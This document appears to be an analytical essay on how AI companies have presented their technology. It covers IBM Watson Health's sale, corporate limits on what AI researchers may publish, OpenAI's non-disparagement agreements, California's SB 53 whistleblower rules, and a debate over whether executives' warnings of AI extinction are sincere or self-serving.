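In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell its health data and analytics business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. The two firms did not disclose the price, which press reports put at more than $1 billion. IBM had spent about $4 billion buying the companies that made up much of the business.

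### Why IBM changed its message

In 1997 IBM was selling fast computers, and a machine that only calculated was an attractive product. By the 2010s it was trying to sell software and advice, and was asking customers to pay for a machine's judgment. A hospital will not pay millions of dollars for a cancer adviser that its maker describes as unintelligent. IBM also needed to convince investors that it could grow, since its revenue fell year over year for 22 consecutive quarters between 2012 and 2017.

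The rival explanation, that the technology had changed and IBM simply described it accurately, has considerable merit. Deep Blue did not learn and could only play chess, whereas Watson learned from examples and handled ordinary English, including puns. Calling Watson a mere calculator would have been misleading, and IBM's researchers had reason to be proud of it.

Watson's 2011 victory on the television quiz show Jeopardy! was weak evidence that its method would work in a hospital. Watson had become good at the quiz by practising on thousands of clues, each with one agreed answer. IBM had nothing comparable to train it on for cancer, because doctors often disagree about the best treatment and it can take years to learn whether a patient has benefited. The company began selling a cancer product before it had shown that patients did better with it, and was still promoting it in 2017, when IBM's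 own staff were listing the product's unsafe recommendations.

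## What companies let their researchers and employees say, 2018–2025

IBM's internal presentations criticizing Watson became public only because STAT reporters obtained them. By then technology companies employed many of the leading AI researchers, whose papers readers tend to trust more than advertisements. But an employer can read a paper before anyone outside the company does, and can set terms for what its staff say during and after their employment.

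Companies have good reasons for some of their control over what researchers publish. A paper can reveal a trade secret, expose users' data or help criminals attack a product. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. But reviewing papers before publication can also spare a company embarrassment, and readers of the finished paper can't tell which purpose the review served.

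### Google's "sensitive topics" review

In 2020 Google added a "sensitive topics" check to its standard review of papers, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters report based on internal documents and interviews. Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before taking up topics such as the oil industry, COVID-19, content recommendation software and bias in Google's own services.

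That summer a senior manager told researchers writing a paper on recommendation software, which YouTube uses to choose videos for its viewers, to "take great care to strike a positive tone" but not to hide from the real challenges. The draft had warned that such software can promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarization. The published version said that it can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and the researchers removed all mention of Google's products. Recommendation software can have both kinds of effect, so the published sentence was accurate.

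Another paper found that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about it, and the authors cut a passage on possible breaches of copyright and European privacy law. Here the main finding stayed in the paper, and a company may reasonably not want its computer scientists to give legal opinions in print.

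Google declined to comment on the Reuters report. That month, Jeff Dean, its head of AI research, said Google supported research on AI ethics and was working to improve its review process. He said Google researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year.

### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Dean was responding to the departure of Timnit Gebru, who had led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru and six co-authors, four of them at Google, had submitted a conference paper on the risks of large language models. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes a draft. The draft argued that training the models used a great deal of energy and that the training text was too large for anyone to check for racist and abusive language. It also warned that the models' fluent text could easily fool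 people. Google had a commercial interest in the subject because its search engine already relied on a language model.

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces both sides' accounts. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she began writing it, and had asked more than 30 researchers for comments. By her account, a senior manager then called her to a meeting at a few hours' notice and ordered her to retract the paper by the following week. Her own manager could read her the criticisms from a confidential document, but she was not supposed to know who had written them. Gebru told the Los Angeles Times (*Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity*, 2020) that Google wanted its employees' names taken off the paper if she would not retract it.

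Dean told staff that the authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks. He wrote that the paper ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. He said Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met several conditions, such as naming everyone it had consulted, and that Google had accepted her resignation. Gebru said Google had fired her. Their accounts of the timetable may both be right, since telling the policy staff about a planned paper is different from submitting a finished draft.

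Dean had a point about energy. The draft cited a 2019 estimate that one elaborate training method would produce 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2021 a group that included Dean calculated that this was about 88 times too high for Google's own data centres, though the 2019 researchers lacked figures that only Google had.

But the review seems to have been unusual. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that Google's reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Gebru's draft had 128 references, including some to work on efficiency, and the conference had its own reviewers to catch omissions. They accepted the paper, which appeared in March 2021 and almost certainly gained readers from the dispute.

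### How accurate papers can mislead

Suppose a company's researchers complete 100 accurate studies of its AI products. Fifty find that a product works well and 50 find a serious flaw. The company approves 90% of the favourable studies and 30% of the unfavourable ones, so it publishes 45 favourable papers and 15 unfavourable ones. Readers see 60 papers, 75% of them favourable, although only half of the studies were. Checking the papers for errors would not reveal this selection, because each paper is accurate.

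A reader who knew the approval rates could correct for them, because 45 divided by 0.9 and 15 divided by 0.3 both give 50. But companies don't publish these rates, and outsiders seldom learn how many papers never appeared. Some studies never begin, and if researchers avoid subjects that might cause trouble, a company can truthfully say it blocked nothing. Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist who wrote the disputed paper with Gebru, feared "a chilling effect" on later research.

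Selective publication has been measured in medicine. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration with the versions in medical journals. The regulator had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and 3 were published as not positive. A doctor relying on the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the regulator had judged only 51% positive. Turner's group could measure the gap because drug companies had to tell the regulator about their trials. AI companies have no general duty to register their studies.

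### Tighter rules at DeepMind and OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had made it harder for its researchers to publish (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026). Google had reason to worry about helping its rivals, because OpenAI had built its GPT models on the transformer, the design behind most large language models, which Google researchers had published in 2017.

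Researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's models performed worse than others, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, which looks like the filter in the example above. But they said it had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which a company that only wanted to look better than its rivals would have wanted to publish. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to wider research.

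Nicholas Carlini, the lead author of the study that had found the Harry Potter page, had left DeepMind a month earlier. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years. He wanted scientific papers free of "the puff of a PR release" and of lawyers' hedging, and said DeepMind's leaders did not share this view. He seemed from outside to publish without difficulty, but he said he had done so only by forcing his way through regardless of the rules, where a less established researcher might have given up.

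Carlini declined to describe particular disputes, so his word is the only evidence readers have for them. He was also joining Anthropic, a competitor, though he admitted that other recruits might not get the assurances it had given him.

The publication rules may have caused DeepMind to lose staff. Zeki Data, which tracks AI researchers and engineers, found that DeepMind hired about 12 of them for each one who left in spring 2023, but only about two in summer 2026. Zeki's founder linked the decline to the new rules. Current and former employees also told Nolan about low morale, rivals' pay offers and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public, so it is unclear how much the rules contributed.

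The disagreements at OpenAI were about policy and economics, so they involved few trade secrets. In its 2018 charter, the company had predicted that sharing policy research would become more important as its other publishing shrank. Miles Brundage, who had run the company's policy research, left in October 2024. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he wrote that some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry and that he had helped write OpenAI's, but that they had "become too much" for him. He also said that people often dismissed urgent claims about AI as hype when they came from industry.

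The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. According to WIRED's sources, cited in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". They said at least one colleague had also left. Other sources told WIRED that OpenAI had grown wary of publishing research on job losses and preferred findings such as one that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, the economists' chief reported to Chris Lehane, who ran global affairs and is an expert in damage control.

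OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should discuss hard subjects, but that it was also "an actor in the world" and people expected it to take responsibility for the outcomes. Kwon was giving a reason why a company should treat its research differently than a university does, which is close to what Cunningham had complained about. Most of the evidence comes from unnamed people describing internal messages, and no blocked paper has become public for outsiders to judge.

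### Lemoine and Hinton at Google

Employees can also go to the public directly. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was testing whether an experimental chatbot called LaMDA produced hateful language when he became convinced it was sentient (able to have feelings). After managers rejected the idea, he told the Washington Post in June 2022 and put an edited transcript of his conversations with LaMDA online. Google suspended him, then dismissed him in July. It called his claim "wholly unfounded" and said he had broken its rules on protecting product information.

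The transcript is weak evidence for Lemoine's claim. He told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. A program trained to continue conversations will tend to answer yes to such a question whether or not it feels anything.

Google had an interest in denying that its product had feelings, but most specialists agreed with the company. Google also tolerated milder claims. In an essay published by The Economist the same week, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president, wrote that he had increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent when he used LaMDA. He kept his job, presumably because he had claimed less and had permission to publish.

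Geoffrey Hinton, whose neural network research helped make modern AI possible, resigned from Google in 2023, aged 75. He wrote on Twitter that he had left to talk about AI's dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had acted very responsibly. He told an interviewer that his praise of Google would be more credible now that he had left. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, thanked him and said the company remained committed to a responsible approach. Hinton did not say that anyone had silenced him. He had been weighing his words for Google's sake, and no one could have learned this from the company's written rules.

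### OpenAI's exit agreements

In its exit papers, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which is a promise not to criticize the company, and warned that they could lose even vested equity if they refused. Much of their pay was equity, a stake in the company that could be worth millions of dollars. Equity vests once an employee has worked long enough to earn it, and companies do not normally take it back afterwards. A non-disparagement agreement restricts more than a duty to keep secrets does, because it can forbid criticism based entirely on public facts.

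In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms of an agreement that barred former OpenAI employees who signed it from criticizing the company. The ban lasted for life, and even acknowledging the agreement violated it, according to Piper's report, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. This secrecy made the ban more misleading, because the public wouldn't know to discount former employees' silence. If four of ten departing employees had serious concerns and all ten signed, the public would hear no criticism, just as if all ten had left happy.

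Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. He believed this meant giving up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. That he refused anyway is evidence that he wanted to be free to criticize OpenAI, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said the provision should never have been in its documents and that he "did not know this was happening". Days later, Vox published papers for the holding company that handled the equity. The papers gave OpenAI sweeping powers over that equity, and Altman had signed them in April 2023, according to Business Insider. His signature shows that he approved those powers, but not that he had read the passages granting them or knew how OpenAI was using them.

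On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Quartz reported that the company dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people who had already signed, unless the company had also promised not to criticize them. Former employees still had confidentiality duties.

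In July whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from reporting concerns to regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. OpenAI said its policies protected such reports.

### What the remedies protect

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticizing the company over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. If those routes failed, they wanted companies to let staff go public without retaliation. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people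 who report illegal acts, and that many of the dangers that worried them were not illegal.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for giving few details. But people bound by confidentiality would have had to leave out details whether their evidence was strong or weak, so the letter's vagueness is weak evidence of how serious the problems were.

The letter's request was not binding, but California wrote part of it into law in September 2025 with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. The law applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers may not use a contract or policy to stop protected employees from reporting a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Employees need only reasonable cause to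 believe that what they report is true, and may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people with authority inside the company, as Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* explains. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

SB 53 protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and it does not protect people who take their concerns to a newspaper. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, so Gebru's concerns about bias and Cunningham's about economic research would not have qualified. An agreement like OpenAI's could no longer stop a safety researcher from reporting a catastrophic risk to the attorney general,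 but the law does not generally forbid companies from paying former employees not to speak publicly.

Outsiders can also have trouble telling which companies the law covers. In January 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to meet the definition of a frontier developer, presumably because other companies had not disclosed how much computing power they used.

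No whistleblower law removes the financial reason to keep quiet. An employee with $2 million in company shares who thinks a public warning would cut the shares' value by 5% expects to lose $100,000 by speaking, even if the employer never retaliates. People who leave may have the opposite incentive. Criticism can draw attention, as Coxon's warning did when he left Anthropic in September 2026, and it can bring them donors for a new organization or a welcome from a competitor.

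Todor Markov, who left OpenAI for Anthropic, filed a court declaration in April 2025 supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In it, he said Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit agreements. Markov had interests on both sides of the case. His new employer competed with OpenAI, but he told Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, that much of his life's savings was still in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

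## Why AI companies warn of extinction: the dispute over motive, 2023–2026

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate committee to regulate his industry. He wanted federal licences for AI developers and checks by outside auditors, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. Two weeks later he signed a one-sentence statement from another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked the risk with pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*).

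Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed too, as did co-founders of all three companies. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed, many of whom had no AI company to promote. IBM had once played down its computers to avoid frightening customers, but the heads of three leading AI companies were telling the public that their technology might kill everyone. People soon disagreed about why they were doing so.

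### Four explanations

AI companies may warn of extinction because the warnings advertise their products. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that takes a technology's claimed power for granted and so advertises it. Vinsel was complaining about academics and journalists, but others have since applied the idea to company heads. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies worth trillions of dollars need to be selling something enormously powerful, and that buyers will trust a program powerful enough to end civilization with routine tasks such as answering email. If this is why the companies warn, anyone selling advanced AI should find it useful to do the same.

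Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *At the Frontier of Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt*, traces the tactic of spreading fear to IBM and counts Anthropic's 2026 decision to withhold its Mythos model as an example. In the 1970s Gene Amdahl, an engineer who had left IBM to build competing computers, accused its sales staff of spreading "fear, uncertainty, and doubt" about his machines. But IBM was frightening customers away from a competitor's product. A company that calls its own product dangerous gives customers a reason to avoid it, unless they conclude that only its maker is careful enough to trust. Kherroubi Garcia thinks the companies want customers to reach that conclusion.

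Other critics argue that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made this argument in 2023, and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, made a similar one. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Timnit Gebru called the warnings a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI. The critics' argument implies that lawmakers and journalists paid less attention to present harms as the warnings spread.

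A third group suspects regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of it in October 2023. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who invests in AI start-ups, said the same month that large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with freely available models. In September 2026 David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). One would expect companies with this motive to lobby for strict rules, especially ones their competitors would find harder to follow.

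The remaining possibility is that the speakers believe their warnings. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt". If so, one would expect them to have voiced the fear before they had anything to sell, and to be willing to give something up because of it.

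These explanations can all be true at once, since a founder who fears AI may also notice that warning about it brings publicity. But they lead to different expectations about who would warn, when they would start and what they would ask lawmakers for.

### Which companies warned

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were unusual among the leaders of big technology companies:

| Company | What its leaders have said |
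|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman signed the 2023 statement |
| Anthropic | Amodei signed it and has often repeated the warning |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis signed it and said the world could not afford to delay as it had over climate change |
| Google | Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said "the biggest risk could be missing out" |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving |
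| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid |
| Amazon | Jeff Bezos, the founder, said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped" |
| Apple | Tim Cook, asked about extinction in 2023, called for regulation without answering the question |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang said in 2026 that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030 |

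There were exceptions. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed the 2023 statement. Elon Musk has warned about AI since 2014 and now runs a company that develops it.

The table is evidence against the idea that the whole industry uses fear as advertising. Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models to its own customers, so it had much the same reason as OpenAI to make them seem powerful, and its chief executive said he wasn't worried. But Microsoft also had other, decades-old businesses to protect. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, so they may gain more from dramatic claims than they lose. Start-ups at the 1984 AI convention in Austin boasted more than IBM did for a similar reason.

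DeepMind's Hassabis and Google's Pichai work for the same shareholders and sell the same models, but according to the Future of Life Institute, DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews and Google's leaders do not. A motive shared by the whole company can't explain this difference, but the two men also have different jobs and backgrounds. Hassabis has to attract researchers, some of whom want to make AI safe, while Pichai has to reassure investors. Hassabis founded a company to build human-level AI, while Pichai rose through Google's web products. People who expect AI to become extremely powerful are more likely both to found a laboratory to build it and to be afraid of it.

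Leaders who dismiss the danger have interests as well. Huang told CBS in September 2026 that AI executives who talked about the end of the world "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he added that he didn't know what their motives were. Hong (2026) notes in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that Huang's company, Nvidia, supplies the chips that much of the AI industry runs on. A slowdown would probably mean fewer orders for Nvidia. Dina (2026) reports in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that weeks earlier Huang had said laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two remarks are compatible, because his 0% referred only to the chance of the world ending by 2030 and he still called concern about AI safety legitimate. But his emphasis changed in the month when competitors and members of Congress began calling for a slower pace.

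### What the founders said before they had products

Several founders voiced these fears years before they had a product. In 2011, a year after he helped found DeepMind, Shane Legg told an interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI was founded that December and began selling its first product in 2020. Amodei co-wrote a 2016 paper on accidents that AI systems might cause, seven years before Anthropic released Claude.

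The founders' warnings from before 2023 are the best evidence that the fear is sincere, and they rule out the idea that the founders invented it that year to sell chatbots. The founders could still have had other incentives, because a founder without customers needs donors and staff. Musk, who became OpenAI's most important early backer, had called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. Altman therefore had at least one listener in 2015 who would welcome such a warning.

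The early record also suggests why someone would build a technology he feared. In a May 2015 email to Musk, later made public through their legal dispute, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so he thought it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. Anthropic's founders have reasoned similarly, wanting careful developers to be among the leaders. The argument is consistent, but it is also convenient for ambitious people, since it implies that what they already wanted to do is the responsible choice.

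Altman's later statements varied more than Amodei's. In early 2023 he still said the worst case was "lights out for all of us". By 2025 he was writing that living through the arrival of superhuman AI would feel "impressive but manageable", and he told Congress that requiring government approval for AI models would be "disastrous" for American leadership, the Future of Life Institute reports. On 12 September 2026, days after Coxon's warning spread, he agreed with Amodei that developers needed to slow down.

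Altman may have changed his mind as the evidence changed, but each message also suited the politics of the time. In 2023 senators were asking how to regulate AI, in 2025 the government wanted to beat China, and in September 2026 voters were alarmed and an election was seven weeks away. His early fear was probably real, but it is hard to tell from his later statements how strong it still is.

### What the companies asked lawmakers for

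US vice-president JD Vance has said that AI companies are "begging the government to regulate them" (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*). Huang told CBS nearly the opposite, that the companies want relief from existing laws. He may have meant competition law, which rivals could be breaking if they agree to slow down together.

A rule can favour large companies even if it treats everyone alike. Suppose every AI developer has to spend $10 million a year on safety tests. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the tests, but a start-up with $20 million would spend half. Exempting small developers removes this advantage. The rule may still hurt a company that gives its models away, as Meta did, because such a company can't cut off a customer who misuses a model. LeCun and Ng were mainly worried about rules of this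 kind.

OpenAI's lobbying does not fit the theory well. The company told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents that Time published in June 2023. It opposed draft language in the European Union's AI Act that could have put general-purpose models under the law's strictest rules. In May 2023, six days before the extinction statement appeared, Altman, its chief executive, said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, and then took the remark back. The high-risk category mostly covered uses such as hiring and lending, so a person could fear extinction and still think the category a poor fit for a language model. Even so, OpenAI was asking for lighter rules in Europe while Altman called for licences in Washington.

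In 2024, a California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued them if they failed to take reasonable care and a catastrophe followed. The bill was milder than the licences Altman had requested, because developers would not have needed permission to release a model, and it exempted nearly all start-ups. OpenAI still opposed it, as did Google and Meta. OpenAI's Jason Kwon wrote that such rules should come from the federal government. That position was reasonable in 2024, but it looks weaker given that Altman testified against federal approval the next year.

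Musk supported California's 2024 AI safety bill, SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes that would weaken the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After lawmakers made some of them, it said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it ignored smaller models that might also be dangerous. Anthropic then supported SB 53, a 2025 law that mostly requires large developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. OpenAI did not endorse SB 53 and asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European rules.

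In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why Anthropic had preferred disclosure until then. He wrote that the exact risks had been unclear in 2023 and 2024, and that rules written too early might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He now wanted outside experts to test every model above a certain size for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

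Such a law would apply to Anthropic before almost anyone else, and a hostile government could use it against the company. That makes the request more burdensome than Altman's in 2023, since Altman later opposed what he had asked for. But the law would burden Anthropic less than its competitors if the company already does much of the testing. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives, makes this objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), saying that Amodei asks only for rules that give Anthropic an advantage. The objection is fair, but a company that believes in a precaution will usually have adopted it already, so Anthropic would look just as self-interested if it were entirely sincere.

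### Whether extinction stories distract people

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction argument in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same tone.

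The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. In the February experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, as if 28 of every 100 readers had moved up by one point. In the June experiment, the rise was 0.25. Concern about immediate harms did not fall as a result. Ratings of AI's capacity to cause them rose by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, though the June rise could easily be chance.

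The May experiment produced the best evidence that extinction warnings distract from immediate harms. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After an adjustment for the number of tests, the drop just missed the threshold. In the larger June experiment, the ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The June participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

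The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its results support, since they show no consistent sign of distraction in people who have just read five headlines. Bender and the other critics are at least as worried about legislators, editors and funders, who have limited time and money. A survey of the public can't show what happens to those groups' priorities, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes. It also can't show why anyone issued a warning, because a company could try to distract the public and fail, or distract it without meaning to.

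Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the claim that warnings of extinction distract from present harms, though they accept that some trade-offs exist. They note that Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 while vetoing the one on catastrophes, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. These examples show that politicians kept acting on present harms, but nobody knows how much more they would have done without the warnings. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has warned about the dangers of AI for years.

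### The comparison with tobacco

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an article for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI companies protect themselves from regulation by pointing to a future harm so large that discrimination and deepfakes seem minor beside it. He contrasts this new method with that of cigarette makers, who cast doubt on a present harm. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss research linking smoking to disease. They decided to call for more evidence instead of attacking the findings directly.

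One objection to the comparison is that officials who believed the cigarette companies had a reason to wait, while officials who believe that AI could kill everyone have a reason to restrict it at once. Kayser-Bril answers that the warnings also persuade officials that only the developers understand the technology well enough to control it. His example is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, who repeated the extinction statement in September 2023 and then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had adopted. But if the companies hoped to escape regulation by talking about extinction, they did not succeed in the EU, where the AI Act passed in 2024 kept its rules on discrimination and deepfakes and added duties for the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

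Kayser-Bril also notes that the nuclear industry has always played down the danger of its reactors. He offers this as proof that the AI companies' strategy is new, but it could equally suggest that frightening the public is usually bad for business. Defenders of the advertising theory can reply that a reactor's ability to melt down is of no use to its buyers, whereas an AI model that can plan a cyberattack can probably also do useful programming. This reply is weaker for loss of control, the danger AI executives mention most often when they talk about extinction, because customers have no use for a model that ignores instructions.

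The evidence of intent is also much weaker than it was for the cigarette companies. Lawsuits eventually forced those companies to release internal papers showing that they had doubted their own public statements. Kayser-Bril has no such papers from AI companies, and he thinks their leaders more likely noticed that the story worked than agreed on it in secret. His best example is Musk, who signed a public letter in March 2023 asking laboratories to pause work on the most powerful models for six months. Musk was founding an AI company at about the same time. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign the letter.

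The tobacco comparison fits better when the harm is already happening. Kayser-Bril describes a 2026 trial over addictive design in which experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence against the companies' products was too weak. Cigarette companies had made the same argument. The leaders of Meta and YouTube seldom warn of extinction.

### How a sincere warning can still serve the company

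Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he says, but objects to him on other grounds. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". It proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading AI company, that laboratories in democratic countries agree on common limits, and that the United States coordinate with China. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

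Karpf doubts that this would restrain the company. He writes that banks tolerate the inspectors in their offices because the government requires them to, and that evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees beside them would eventually apply for jobs there. He also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone selling shares. Altman, whom Karpf considers less sincere, said the same weekend that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. The delay was a sacrifice only if OpenAI was otherwise ready to go public.

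In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) argues that AI companies gain authority from their leaders' essays about AI, whatever the writers intend. He compared two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace". Altman's is about a thousand words long, while Amodei's is about ten thousand and much more cautious in style. Barkett found that both writers say they are not prophets and then make prophecies, present human-level AI as the next step in history, and acknowledge risks within a hopeful story. Both also imply that companies like theirs are indispensable. He thinks competitors would have tried to sound different if they could, so the similarity must come partly from their position in the industry.

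This would explain why a warning can help a company even if its author is honest. A reader who accepts that the technology is coming and is dangerous will probably want experts to manage it, and most of those experts work for the companies. But Barkett read only two essays, and both were mainly about AI's benefits. He didn't compare them with essays by people outside the industry, who may argue the same way when they write about the future, and he acknowledges that imitation or shared market pressures could account for some of the similarity. His method also can't show whether readers were persuaded.

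Events in Washington that month suggest that the authority had limits. On 29 September 2026 the heads of several AI companies agreed at the White House to a set of voluntary safety principles. President Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Zuckerberg, who had largely dismissed the danger, wrote the draft, and Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). If Amodei and Altman had warned of the danger in order to write the rules themselves, they did not succeed on this occasion.

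Huang and other executives questioned Amodei about his public warnings at a White House lunch, and he replied that it was important to be honest, according to unnamed sources cited in Stan (2026), *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House*. He was speaking privately to a group that included a critical supplier and several competitors, and he had little to gain from them by saying this. His reply is therefore slightly better evidence of sincerity than the same words in a published essay, though he could have guessed that someone would repeat it.

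## Overstated AI products and results, 2023–2026

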